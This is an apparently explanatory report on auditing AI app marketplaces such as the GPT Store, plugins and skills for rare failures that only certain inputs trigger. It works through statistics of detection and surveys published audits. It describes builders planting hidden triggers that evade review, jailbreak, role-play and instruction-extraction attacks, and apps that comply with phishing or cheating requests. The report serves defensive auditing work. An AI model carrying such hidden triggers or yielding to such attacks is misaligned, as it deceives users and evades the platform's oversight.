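# Auditing third-party AI app marketplaces for rare, input-dependent misbehaviour

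## What is an AI app marketplace, and what is a rare, input-dependent failure?

An AI app marketplace is an online catalogue where third parties publish their own adaptations of a company's AI model for other people to use. The best known is OpenAI's GPT Store, which offers custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that someone has set up for one purpose, such as chemistry tutoring or holiday planning. The *platform* is the company that runs the catalogue, and a *builder* is anyone who configures and publishes an entry. In this report, an *app* is any custom chatbot, plugin or agent skill that a builder publishes. Agent skills are packaged instructions that a model loads when a task calls for them.

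An app's auditor can be the platform that reviews it or an outside researcher who tests it. Auditing is difficult for both because an app built on a language model can behave well in nearly every conversation and badly in a few, depending on what the user types. For example, a chemistry tutor may explain reactions correctly for months, then write an entire graded lab report for one pupil who frames the request as a role-play. An auditor who chats with the tutor ten times will very likely see nothing wrong.

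### What a builder can set

*Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025) describes what the builder of a custom GPT can supply. The system prompt is plain-language text that sets the chatbot's role and limits, and the platform places it before every conversation. Knowledge files are documents the GPT can consult. Actions connect the GPT to outside services, so a user can ask in ordinary words for a delivery date or a table booking. None of these changes the underlying model, and every custom GPT starts with that model's abilities and safety mechanisms.

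According to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, a plugin can contain skills, connected apps that link it to outside accounts, templates that help administrators set up those links, and extensions such as forms and interactive views. OpenAI uses "app" only for the link to a service such as Slack, and *connected app* has that narrower meaning below. Some plugins contain only skills. Others include tools that run on an MCP server, a program that the builder operates and the model calls through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol.

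The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore likens the skills that Anthropic offers for its Claude models to specialised working manuals, which may include examples, reference files and scripts (small programs that the model can run) as well as prose. Google's new skills for its chatbot Gemini use an open file format called SKILL.md, and Elbadil's *جوجل تستبدل «Gems» بـ«Skills» في Gemini اعتبارًا من 17 نوفمبر* reports that this lets users move them to Claude and ChatGPT. Moving a skill would also move any flaw in it.

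The newer formats also let the assistant choose which apps to use in a conversation. Users opened a custom GPT to talk to it, whereas ChatGPT brings in installed plugins automatically whenever they seem relevant. Gemini can do the same with skills. It can combine several in one conversation, and a user may have up to 100 active at once. Some failures may therefore occur only when two apps are present together, and an auditor who tests each app alone would not find them.

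### Who can see what

A visitor to the GPT Store sees a GPT's name, description, category, usage figures and builder. The store hides the instructions, files and actions from users and outside reviewers. Rodriguez and colleagues stress that outsiders therefore have only inputs and replies to examine. OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* describes an exception inside companies, a "Can view settings" permission that opens a GPT's configuration to chosen colleagues.

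Plugins and skills are somewhat more open. A ChatGPT user can review a plugin's description, skills, connected apps and setup requirements before installing it. The recipient of a shared Gemini skill can inspect its contents before installing it, according to *Google начала отключать Gems в личных аккаунтах Gemini* (2026). But the builder of a remote server submits a web address and keeps the code, so neither the user nor an outside auditor can read it.

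The platform sees the most. It holds the configuration or package, can scan the definitions of the tools that a server offers, and has the traffic. OpenAI, for example, makes conversations with GPTs available to its business customers through a compliance system. But the platform does not automatically see the server's code. The builder's view of the conversation is limited. *Plugins*, OpenAI's guidelines for builders, forbids a plugin's server from reconstructing the full chat log and restricts it to the snippets that ChatGPT or the model selects. A server that follows this rule can react only to those snippets. A skill's instructions, however, enter the model's context and can make the model's behaviour depend on anything the user has said.

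### From custom GPTs to plugins and skills

OpenAI announced on 11 September 2026 that it is closing the custom GPT format. Its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* give the schedule for company workspaces: migration tools from 22 September, no new GPTs after 26 October, and retirement on 11 December. Workspaces with an approved deferral, and those under FedRAMP (the US government's security programme for cloud services), have until 11 February 2027. These dates are for Enterprise customers, but OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* extends the transition to all ChatGPT plans. The news site enlinea.pe reported a notice to users that also gives the 11 December date. OpenAI had already stopped people with personal accounts from creating GPTs by August.

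In early December, the retirement date had not yet passed. *Retiro de GPT personalizados* (Blanco, 2026) repeated the date on 2 December, although OpenAI had warned in September that its dates might change.

A GPT's clean record does not carry over to the plugin that replaces it. Migration can turn the GPT's instructions into a skill and transfer its files, but builders will often have to rebuild custom actions, and OpenAI's notice to users warns that the plugin may work differently. OpenAI advises builders to try the plugin on the tasks they normally give the GPT, which helps catch broken features but is unlikely to reveal a failure that only unusual inputs trigger.

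Plugins must pass a review before OpenAI lists them in its public directory, which ChatGPT shares with the coding agent Codex. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, the builder verifies a personal or corporate identity and uploads the package. Automated checks cover the plugin's description and skills, and the builder can't submit until the skill scans finish successfully. If the plugin has an MCP server, OpenAI also scans its tools, and the builder gives the review team five positive test cases (prompts with the results they should produce), three negative ones (requests the plugin should turn down) and a video of the plugin at work. Plugins made only of skills need no test cases.

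After publication, OpenAI scans the server every day. Changes that pass the automated checks go live without a new package. If a check flags a change, OpenAI holds it back and keeps the approved definition of the tool in use. The findings show builders the tool's metadata, meaning its name, description and declared inputs. A server could presumably start returning different results under an unchanged description, and a check on the metadata alone would not detect this. OpenAI's guidelines require tools to behave as described and prohibit hidden side effects. Builders can lose their place in the programme for hidden behaviour, but only after someone has found it.

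Some plugins never go through OpenAI's review. OpenAI asks builders to submit only the plugins they want to make public, and builders can also share a plugin directly as a ZIP file. Plugins shared this way can include lifecycle hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set points in a session. OpenAI bars these hooks from its public directory. Listed plugins can also receive an "OpenAI Verified" badge, which OpenAI awards after reviewing their quality, reliability and usefulness. OpenAI tells customers that the badge does not replace their own security review.

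Google is making a similar change by replacing Gems with Skills. Gems are customised versions of Gemini that people can share as they would a Google Doc, according to Google's *Introducing Gems sharing in the Gemini app, including admin controls* (2025). The rollout of Skills starts on 5 October in Google's Workspace office suite and on 13 October in the Gemini app, according to McNeal's *Google maps out transition plan to replace Gemini Gems with Skills* (2026).

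The March 2027 date reported for the end of Gems is the earliest possible date for business accounts. Elbadil gives 1 March for these and 1 June for education accounts. Infobae's *La fecha en la que Google borrará los "Gems" de Gemini* (2026), citing Google's help centre, reported that Gems would become read-only for adults with personal accounts on 17 November 2026 and disappear on 17 December. Siddiqui (2026), in *Google adds file attachments and sharing to Gemini Skills as Gems retire*, confirmed on 17 November that they had become read-only.

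### Where a failure comes from

The same bad reply can have quite different causes, and the cause decides who can fix it and how hard it is to find.

An app can inherit a failure from its base model. Suppose a model tends to give way when a user insists. A maths tutor built on it will correct a pupil's wrong answer twice and accept it the third time, even though its builder never told it to give way. Every other tutor built on that model is likely to share the fault. A change of base model can also introduce a failure suddenly. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026), a user described a custom GPT that failed to reuse data it had already fetched when asked a follow-up question, and linked the fault to a new model, GPT-5.6. This is only one user's diagnosis, but if it is right, the app's behaviour changed with its base model, and a test that used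 only opening questions would have missed the fault.

Careless configuration is the second source. Suppose the builder of a fitness-coaching app instructs it to "keep clients motivated and never send them elsewhere", meaning gyms and rival trainers. When a client mentions chest pain during a run, the app encourages him to push through. The builder meant no harm and would change the instruction if told about the problem. An outdated price list in the app's knowledge files is a more ordinary example of careless configuration.

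A builder can also plant the failure deliberately. For example, a builder might instruct a shopping adviser to recommend the builder's own brand whenever someone asks about baby monitors, while it compares all other products fairly. The builder wants the trigger to stay unnoticed and writes the test cases for the platform's review, so they are unlikely to include one about baby monitors.

Rodriguez and colleagues tried to tell inherited failures from added ones by comparing custom GPTs with the plain models GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They concluded that most violations came from the model, and that customisation tended to amplify the model's tendencies rather than create new kinds of failure. This is useful evidence about inherited failures, and it shows that the categories overlap, since a builder's instructions can make an existing weakness worse. It is much weaker evidence about planted failures.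 The researchers used directed tests, which are prompts written to provoke suspected violations, in romance, cybersecurity and academic work. These prompts would seldom contain a trigger that a builder had chosen for its obscurity.

### Trigger, trigger rate and failure rate

A trigger is the feature of an input, or of its context, that makes an app misbehave. The triggers in the examples above are a third round of insistence, a mention of chest pain, and a question about baby monitors. The trigger rate, *t*, is the share of ordinary conversations that contain the trigger.

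An app may meet its trigger and still behave well. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a good reply on one occasion and a bad one on the next. The elicitation probability is the chance that one given input produces the misbehaviour when the app answers it once. Let *c* be the average of that chance over the inputs that contain the trigger. If the app never misbehaves without the trigger, the share of its ordinary conversations that go wrong, its failure rate *p*, is

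*p* = *t* × *c*

Suppose chest pain comes up in 1 of 200 conversations with the fitness coach, and the coach gives dangerous advice in one fifth of those. Its failure rate *p* is then 0.005 × 0.2 = 0.001, or one conversation in a thousand. More generally, *p* is the average elicitation probability over all ordinary conversations, which equals this product when the probability is zero in every conversation without the trigger.

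An app's failure rate depends on its users as well as its configuration. If a cardiac clinic recommends the coach to its patients and chest pain comes up in 1 of 20 conversations, the failure rate rises to 1 in 100, even though the configuration hasn't changed.

An app is defective if its failure rate for the misbehaviour under audit is above zero. Rodriguez and colleagues apply a similar rule. They count a GPT as non-compliant if a single tested reply breaks the policy, because they want to know whether it can produce prohibited content, not how often it does. A directed test that elicits the misbehaviour proves that the elicitation probability of that input is above zero, but the implication for the failure rate depends on whether ordinary users ever type anything like it.

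Two apps can have the same failure rate for different reasons. The shopping adviser might fail every time someone asks about baby monitors, which happens in one conversation in a thousand. A recipe converter might have no trigger and get one conversion in a thousand wrong, whatever the ingredient. An auditor who samples new conversations from ordinary use will find failures in both at the same rate. If the auditor repeats a conversation that went wrong, the shopping adviser will fail again, but the recipe converter probably won't.

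| App | *t* | *c* | *p* | Chance that the failure recurs in ten repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping adviser | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 100% |
| Fitness coach | 0.005 | 0.2 | 0.001 | 89% |
| Recipe converter | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1% |

If a builder receives a complaint about the recipe converter and tries the same question again, they will almost certainly get a correct answer and may dismiss the complaint. Repeating any single question a thousand times would expose the fault with a probability of about 63%. A builder can confirm the shopping adviser's fault by repeating the question once, but somebody has to ask about baby monitors first. A thousand questions about toasters would not reveal it. The fitness coach's errors all affect people with chest pain, whereas the recipe converter's are spread across all its users.

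A failure is input-dependent when the elicitation probability differs between inputs, as it does for the adviser and the coach. An auditor can improve the chance of finding those failures by choosing inputs well, whereas for the converter only the number of conversations affects that chance.

### Measures of an audit, and a running example

Prevalence is the share of apps in a marketplace that are defective. Detection power is the probability that an audit catches a defective app, and it depends on both the app and the audit's design. Suppose, for illustration, that the eight test cases in OpenAI's plugin review were random conversations from ordinary use. An app that fails once in a thousand conversations would pass one test with probability 0.999 and all eight with probability 0.999⁸, or about 0.992, so the detection power would be roughly 0.8%. For an app that fails in half of its conversations,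 it would be over 99%.

The false negative rate of an audit is the share of defective apps that it passes as sound. If 100 apps are defective and the audit catches 30, the rate is 70%. Large audits use a judge, which is a model or classifier that labels each reply as misbehaviour or not. The judge has its own false negative rate, which is the share of bad replies that it marks as acceptable. The two rates can differ widely, because an audit with a perfect judge still misses every defective app whose trigger never appears in the test inputs.

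The calculations from here on use an invented marketplace with round numbers. It has 100,000 apps, of which 100 are defective. Each defective app fails in 1 of 1,000 ordinary conversations. The auditor can run one million test conversations, or ten per app if they are divided equally.

Prevalence is the share of apps that are defective, and the failure rate is the share of a defective app's conversations in which it misbehaves. Both are one in a thousand here. Multiplying them gives a one-in-a-million chance that an auditor who picks an app at random and holds one ordinary conversation with it will see misbehaviour. The failures still matter to users, because a defective app with 50,000 conversations a month misbehaves in about fifty of them.

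The example doesn't specify how the failure rate divides into *t* and *c*. A defective app could resemble the shopping adviser, the fitness coach or the recipe converter, and the difference matters a good deal once the auditor can choose inputs instead of sampling them. The example also gives all 100 defective apps the same failure rate, whereas in a real marketplace some would fail daily and others once a year. Finally, it fixes the number of defective apps in advance, but thousands of apps could inherit a single flaw on the day the platform changes its base model.

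## What have audits of these marketplaces tested and found?

Outside researchers have audited OpenAI's GPT Store several times since it opened in January 2024 and have reported thousands of apps that break its rules. Most of these apps advertised that they broke the rules, broke them often, or broke them when given a standard prompt. An app that misbehaves in one conversation in a thousand would probably have passed all of these audits, though for reasons that differ from audit to audit.

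### Reading what builders advertise

The largest audit, *GPTRACKER* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025), worked mainly from the store's listings. The store's front page shows only about 200 GPTs, so a crawler searched for the rest by entering the 10,000 most common English words into the store's search box. It saved the listing of every GPT returned. The crawler repeated the search every two weeks from 26 March 2024 and revisited known GPTs that had dropped out of the results. By 23 October, after 16 rounds, it had collected listings for 755,297 GPTs.

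The researchers then had a language model, GPT-4o mini, read each GPT's name, description and conversation starters (the builder's sample prompts for new users) and score from 0 to 1 the risk that the GPT broke OpenAI's rules in each of 11 areas, including fraud, malware and pornography. They averaged three scores for each area and kept the 3,166 GPTs that reached 0.70. Two of the researchers read those listings and counted a GPT as misused only if they agreed that it was. That left 2,051 GPTs by 1,634 builders, or 0.27% of the collection.

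The true share is probably higher. The researchers call their count a conservative lower bound because they dropped every GPT on which the two readers disagreed. The scoring step also missed some misused GPTs. The researchers chose its threshold by labelling 459 GPTs by hand, and a threshold of 0.70 caught 83% of the misused ones. But every GPT in that set had scored at least 0.50, so the 83% figure excludes misused GPTs with lower scores.

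The researchers also checked 120 random GPTs that the system had passed and found no misuse, but the sample is small. If 1% of the passed GPTs were misused, that would be about 7,500, more than three times the number found, and a random sample of 120 would still contain none of them about 30% of the time. A search of the passed GPTs for the word "jailbreak", the usual name for a prompt that gets a model to ignore its rules, found four misused ones, three of which had scored 0.69. Shen and colleagues cite another team's manual review of 1,000 GPTs, which found eight misused, or 0.8%. The two teams may have defined misuse differently.

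A more basic reason to treat 0.27% as a floor is that a builder with something to hide will keep it out of the listing. The dishonest shopping adviser would have the same listing as an honest one. The fitness coach's listing would also look normal, since its builder doesn't know about the fault. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't detect a GPT whose text conceals its purpose, unless it links to a suspicious website. They ran 26,275 web domains through security scanners to look for such links, and found 50 malicious domains on 446 GPTs. One builder had published 21 GPTs on subjects such as cryptocurrency, all linking to a harmless-looking site that redirected visitors to a phishing page.

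However, apps that advertise misconduct don't always carry it out. The researchers sent the builders' conversation starters to 1,314 of the misused GPTs. Among conversations that used no tools, the GPTs answered 46% of the starters in the hate speech category and 94% in the government decisions category. Some of the 2,051 may never misbehave, so the 0.27% is a lower bound on the share of apps that advertise misuse and only a rough guide to the share that are defective.

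On 11 September 2024 the researchers reported the 1,804 misused GPTs they had found by then. Two weeks later, OpenAI had removed 1,316 of them (73%). Five builders uploaded a new misused GPT after losing an old one. One did so within days, dropping the word "JAILBROKEN" from the name. The new version may have behaved exactly like the old one, but a check of names would have been less likely to catch it.

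Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, in *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps* (2026), also worked without conversations. They classified the 44,102 data fields that 5,286 GPTs can send to outside services. About 35% of the fields allowed a GPT to pass on sensitive or identifying information, and only 15% of the corresponding privacy policies disclosed this completely. This method helps with rare failures because a builder must declare a field even if the GPT fills it in only one conversation in a thousand. It doesn't cover what the outside service does with the data.

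### Asking for prohibited content

Rodriguez and colleagues tested the apps by talking to them. They chose three areas of OpenAI's policy (romantic companionship, privacy and academic dishonesty) and searched the store with five keywords for each, such as "girlfriend", "hacking" and "homework". The search took less than 25 minutes and returned 821 GPTs. They excluded 39 that lacked a description or produced errors, leaving 782.

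GPT-4o read each GPT's title and description and wrote test prompts to suit it. Five prompts directly asked for something the policy forbids. Five more were deceptive and hid the request in a story or role-play, but the researchers left these out of the large run. GPT-4o also judged each reply against a more detailed version of the policy that the researchers had written. A GPT failed if it gave even one reply that violated this policy.

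By this standard, 459 of the 782 GPTs (58.7%) were non-compliant. The rate was 98.0% for romantic GPTs, about two-thirds for academic ones and 7.4% for cybersecurity ones. Many of the romantic GPTs advertised the non-compliant behaviour in their names. The academic failures were less deliberate. For example, a popular GPT listed only as a tool for searching and summarising documents wrote a complete university essay when asked.

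The researchers traced most violations to the base model because, when they sent 688 of the prompt sets to plain GPT-4, they got the same verdict in 93% of cases. Of the 382 custom GPTs in this group that failed, 348 did so on prompts that GPT-4 also failed, so an auditor could have predicted about nine in ten of the failures without testing any custom GPT. In 34 cases only the custom GPT failed, and in 14 only GPT-4 failed. Those 14 cases suggest that some of the difference is due to chance.

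The evidence for the judge's accuracy is thin. One person labelled 40 pairs of prompts and replies, and the judge agreed on all but one. With so few pairs, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from well under 1% to about 13%. Even a small error rate matters, because a GPT fails if the judge flags any one of its replies. If the judge wrongly flagged 1.5% of acceptable replies, and its errors were independent, about 7.3% of GPTs that gave only acceptable replies would still fail at least one of five tests, which is almost the whole rate reported for cybersecurity GPTs. Errors of this size would explain much less of the high rates for romantic and academic GPTs.

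All 40 pairs came from direct prompts. Earlier, three of the researchers had labelled 30 pairs, half of them from deceptive prompts, to see whether people agreed on what counts as a violation. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, was 0.826 for direct prompts and only 0.126 for deceptive ones. If people can't agree on whether a role-played answer breaks the policy, there is no reliable standard for checking a judge.

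Leaving out the deceptive prompts was reasonable for that purpose, because in preliminary runs they hadn't changed the verdict on any GPT that had passed the direct prompts. But the chemistry tutor that misbehaves only in response to a role-play prompt would pass such an audit. Rodriguez and colleagues say that a GPT they judged compliant may still fail in longer conversations or under more sophisticated requests. Five acceptable replies are also very weak evidence against a failure that occurs once in a thousand conversations.

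The audit found one clear input-dependent failure. A cybersecurity GPT refused to help build a monitoring tool when the prompt said the person being watched had not consented, but helped when the prompt didn't mention consent. The researchers could find this because they were already asking about surveillance and only had to vary the wording.

Time limited the audit more than money did. Writing the prompts and judging the replies cost about $10. But the store offered no programming interface for custom GPTs, so the researchers' software had to operate the ChatGPT website, where a paid account could send 50 messages every three hours. At that pace, sending five messages to each of 782 GPTs takes one account almost ten days. The one million test conversations in the running example would take nearly seven years, even at one message each, but a platform that tests its own apps doesn't face this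 limit.

User reports are unlikely to catch what such tests miss, because most apps have few users. Most of the GPTs that Rodriguez and colleagues tested had fewer than 1,000 recorded chats, though a small group had more than 100,000. Shen and colleagues found that 89% of the GPTs they considered normal had 100 interactions or fewer. An app that fails once in a thousand conversations has about a 90% chance of getting through its first 100 without failing. A GPT's chat count was also a poor predictor of whether it passed (rank correlation 0.07).

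Rodriguez and colleagues had much less success with their report to OpenAI. The company replied after five days and asked them to fill in a public form for each GPT, which the researchers considered impractical for so many GPTs. Two weeks later, seven of the reported GPTs were no longer available.

### Sending the same attacks to every app

Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025) tested the apps' defences in *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*. They took a random 5% of BeeTrove, a public dataset of GPT listings, and found 14,904 GPTs still available. Their software then sent these GPTs prepared prompts for seven types of attack. Some prompts were designed to extract the builder's hidden instructions or get the app to break its rules, for instance through role-play. Others asked for help with cybercrime, such as writing a phishing message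 or malicious code.

One audit concluded that more than 95% of custom GPTs lack adequate protection. A role-play attack worked on 96.5% of those tested, and 92.9% disclosed their instructions. A prompt telling the app to drop all its restrictions worked on only 6.0%. About 31% failed six of the seven tests, 2.5% failed all seven, and fewer than 1% passed them all.

These percentages cover fewer apps than the headline number. The study's counts for each category add up to about 4,650 apps. The researchers tested only 200 apps from each of the categories "Other" and "None", and half of those were the most popular ones, so the tested sample was no longer random, although the original sample was.

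The study's results also conflict with the finding that most failures come from the base model. Ogundoyin and colleagues sent the same attacks to eight plain OpenAI models, and none wrote the phishing message, whereas 91% of the custom GPTs did. The researchers believe customisation weakened the apps, and it may have, but the custom GPTs may have run on different versions of the models. And plain GPT-4 did worse than the custom GPTs on the prompt to drop all restrictions, which it followed and nearly all of them resisted. The comparison by Rodriguez and colleagues seems more informative on the effect of customisation because it matched each custom GPT with a base model on the same tailored prompts, but it covered only three policy areas, and phishing was a small part of one of them.

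An attack that succeeds on almost every app reveals a weakness the apps share, so it does little to distinguish one app from another. If an auditor sent the phishing prompt to both the dishonest shopping adviser and an honest one, their replies would probably be much the same.

### Repeating a question and prolonging a conversation

More recent audits have examined each app more closely. In *Do No Harm?*, Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026) searched the GPT Store in January 2026 with 171 medical keywords and identified 6,233 medical GPTs. They selected 1,500: the 1,000 with the most conversations, the 250 with the fewest, and a random 250 from the middle. They asked each GPT a clinical question from a medical benchmark five times. Between 25% and 30% scored below 0.8 out of 1 for factual accuracy.

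Asking the same question five times gives a rough estimate of how likely that input is to elicit misbehaviour. This could help expose an app like the recipe converter, if its errors were frequent enough, but not an app that is reliable on that question and dangerous on another. Asking five different questions would have revealed more of the range of the app's faults, but less about its consistency.

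The same researchers assessed misuse from listings and found that 49.8% of the sampled GPTs exceeded their risk threshold. They set this threshold by grouping the scores statistically, so the figure isn't a count of GPTs that OpenAI would consider in breach of its policy.

Researchers who study companion chatbots have held longer conversations with fewer apps. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) reports trials in which a user is in crisis. Three characters on the companion platform Character.AI produced at least five warning signs in 85% to 92.5% of trials. The general-purpose model Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 10%, but produced at least one in 46.7%. An audit that fails an app for a single bad reply would rate this model far worse than one that looks for sustained harm.

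*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) describes a test of Character.AI with nine invented users in 25 scenarios. Of the 1,586 exchanges, 35.7% contained a harmful reply. The rate reached 60.3% in exchanges where the user voiced a risky intention and the chatbot responded with support and mirroring, so it depended a good deal on what the user said.

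Failures may also take several turns to appear. *CompanionSafe* (2026) tested ten language models that play characters in seven-turn dialogues. Of the dialogues that became unsafe, 16.4% did so at the first reply and 43.6% after the third turn, including 15.9% at the sixth or seventh. The study tested models rather than store apps and measured how often attacks succeed, so the percentages may not carry over to ordinary use. They do suggest that single-prompt audits would miss many failures.

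These conversational tests measure failure rates of tens of percent in situations that the researchers already considered dangerous, and none was designed to detect rare failures.

### What would have exposed a rare failure

Even when a test input contains the trigger, the judge will miss the misbehaviour unless it is checking for that kind. If a prompt about academic work happened to mention baby monitors, the shopping adviser might recommend its builder's brand, but a judge checking for academic dishonesty would pass the reply.

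| Audit | Apps | What the researchers examined | What could have exposed a rare failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 755,297 | Listings, plus conversation starters for 1,314 GPTs | A revealing listing, link or starter |
| Carrillo and colleagues | 5,286 | Declared data fields | A field used in the failure |
| Rodriguez and colleagues | 782 | Replies to five direct requests | The trigger in one of the five |
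| Ogundoyin and colleagues, attacks | About 4,650 | Replies to standard attack prompts | The trigger in one of the prompts |
| Ogundoyin and colleagues, medical GPTs | 1,500 | Listings, plus five replies to one clinical question | The trigger in that question |

The running example shows the trade-off between breadth and depth. A crawl could collect the listings of all 100,000 apps, including the 100 defective ones, but those listings might not look suspicious. A random sample of 782 apps would leave time to prompt each one, but it would contain fewer than one defective app on average. There is a 46% chance that it would contain none, and then no prompt could find one. An auditor of agent skills can also read the instructions in the package.

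### Why keyword samples do not give marketplace-wide rates

The 58.7% is the share of GPTs that broke OpenAI's rules among those the audit found by searching, and should not be read as the rate for the whole GPT Store. A search for "girlfriend" mostly returns GPTs that present themselves as girlfriends, which the policy prohibits, so the search selects for the same violation the audit then measures. If romantic GPTs made up 1% of the store, their 98% failure rate would add only about one percentage point to the rate for the whole store.

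The overall figure also depends on how many GPTs each keyword group contributed. If the three groups' rates stayed the same, with two-thirds for the academic GPTs, a sample made up of half romantic GPTs and equal shares of the other two groups would have an overall rate of about 68%. If half were cybersecurity GPTs instead, the overall rate would be about 45%.

To estimate a marketplace-wide rate, an auditor needs to know how likely each app was to enter the sample. Let π be the prevalence of defective apps, and let *k* be how many times likelier a search is to return a defective app than a sound one. The share of defective apps in the search results is then, on average, about

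*k*π / (*k*π + 1 − π)

If the true prevalence were 10%, the prevalence in the sample would be about 18% if *k* were 2 and about 5% if *k* were one half. For advertised misconduct, *k* is probably above 1 when the keywords describe that misconduct. For a hidden failure, *k* could be above or below 1, depending on what the app claims to do. None of the keyword audits measured *k*, and a larger sample wouldn't correct the skew, because the search would keep returning the same mixture of apps.

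Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that their rates are a lower bound on policy violations. Apart from false alarms by the judge, this is fair for the 782 GPTs they tested, since more prompts could only have revealed more failures. The rate in the rest of the store could be lower, because most apps there have nothing to do with romance, hacking or homework.

The 10,000 ordinary words that Shen and colleagues used are much less selective, but all are English. Korean GPTs made up 6.3% of the misused GPTs collected and 2.1% of the others. Since misuse varies with language, a search that reaches too few Korean GPTs would distort the overall rate. Search engines also rank their results, so an app that ranks low in every search may never appear. The 0.27% misuse rate is therefore a minimum only for the GPTs collected, and the rate among those the crawler never reached could be higher or lower.

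Random sampling from a public dataset removes only part of the problem. The 5% sample from BeeTrove represents the GPTs that someone else's crawler had found by March 2024. About 11% of the sampled GPTs were no longer accessible when Ogundoyin and colleagues tested them, and if OpenAI had removed some of these for misconduct, the remaining GPTs would look better than the full sample. Carrillo and colleagues combined BeeTrove with another index and still had only 343,122 GPTs, while people had created more than three million by January 2024, some of them private. OpenAI has a complete list, but the store doesn't publish one from which an outsider could draw a random sample.

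## How many test conversations does it take to catch a rare failure in one app?

An auditor needs about 3,000 test conversations with a single app to have a 95% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in a thousand conversations. This assumes that the conversations are independent random samples of ordinary use and that the judge recognises every failure. Well-chosen prompts can greatly reduce the number needed, while prompts that resemble one another increase it.

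### The chance of catching a failure

An app with failure rate *p* gets through one conversation without failing with probability 1 − *p*. It gets through two with probability (1 − *p*)², and through *n* with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor catches the app if it fails at least once, so the detection power is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, derive the same expression for the chance that a program fails at least once while processing *n* inputs. The expression applies to ordinary use as well as audits, so an app with a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 random tests has the same chance of failing at least once in its next 1,000 ordinary conversations.

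| Failure rate | 5 conversations | 100 conversations | 1,000 conversations | 3,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 41% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 4.9% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 9.5% | 63% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 26% |

The same percentages recur in the table because, when *p* is small, the power is approximately 1 − e^(−*np*), which depends only on *np*, the number of failures the auditor can expect to see. If the auditor expects one failure, the power is 63%, and if they expect three, it is 95%. So 1,000 conversations will miss a one-in-a-thousand failure more than a third of the time. Five conversations are enough only for very frequent failures. If an app fails half the time, five conversations have a 97% chance of catching it.

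### What a clean record rules out

In practice, the auditor doesn't know *p*. They have a run of clean conversations and want to know how high the failure rate could still be. The usual method is to find the rate at which *n* conversations would all be clean only 5% of the time, by solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. The solution is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Any higher rate would make the clean record less likely, so statisticians use this value as an upper 95% confidence limit. For large *n*, the limit is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

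Doctors call this approximation the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it in a 1983 medical paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb because of an injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the series, these results were compatible with a risk of anything from 0.4% to 12%. Under the version of the rule in *Statistical Inference for the Occurrence Probability of Rare Events* (Iwasaki and Yoshida, 2005), an event that hasn't happened to any of *n* patients could quite possibly happen to three of the next *n*.

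The approximation is poor for very small samples. For five clean replies, it gives a limit of 60%, but the exact limit is 45%. Browne, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, suggests 3/(*n* + 1.7), which is within about 1% of the exact value for samples of three or more.

Five clean replies, the number Rodriguez and colleagues required of a compliant GPT, are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 45% on that kind of prompt. They don't limit the failure rate on other kinds. Clean replies to direct requests, for example, put no limit on how often the app fails in a role-play.

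Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes 2,995 clean conversations. At 50 messages every three hours, one account would need about 7.5 days to test a single app, even if each conversation had only one message. Testing all 782 GPTs in that audit this way would take about 16 years. Reaching 99% confidence would take 4,603 clean conversations per app.

Averaging the upper limits for separate topics also gives too high a limit for the whole app. Suppose an auditor divides 1,000 clean conversations equally among ten topics, each making up a tenth of ordinary use. The limit for each topic is about 3%, so their average is too. But together the 1,000 conversations justify a limit of 0.3% for the app. Averaging the limits assumes that the auditor was unlucky in all ten topics at once. According to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, combining probabilities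 in this way compounds the pessimism beyond the 5% level the rule specifies.

A clean record also applies only to the version of the app that was tested. If the builder fixes a fault found in testing, the auditor can't simply add the clean conversations from before the fix to those from after it, because the fix has probably made the app safer but may have introduced another fault. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite evidence that some large programs stop becoming more reliable after a long series of fixes, because the next fix is as likely to do harm as good. The auditor has the same problem with every app on a platform when the platform changes its base model.

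### Repeating a prompt or writing a new one

An auditor who can send 1,000 messages could use 1,000 different prompts, or 100 prompts ten times each. If the prompts come at random from ordinary use, each has a probability *t* of containing the trigger. Asking a prompt with the trigger ten times produces at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − *c*)¹⁰, if *c* is the same for every such prompt. The power of the second plan is therefore

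1 − [1 − *t*(1 − (1 − *c*)¹⁰)]¹⁰⁰

The table compares the two plans for three apps that each fail in one of every 1,000 conversations. The shopping adviser and the fitness coach are the same as before. The third app is an email assistant that answers a message in half of its conversations and invents a deadline in one of every 500 of those. The table also shows what happens if the auditor asks each of 100 prompts only once.

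| App | *t* | *c* | 100 prompts, once each | 100 prompts, ten times each | 1,000 different prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping adviser | 0.001 | 1 | 10% | 10% | 63% |
| Fitness coach | 0.005 | 0.2 | 10% | 36% | 63% |
| Email assistant | 0.5 | 0.002 | 10% | 63% | 63% |

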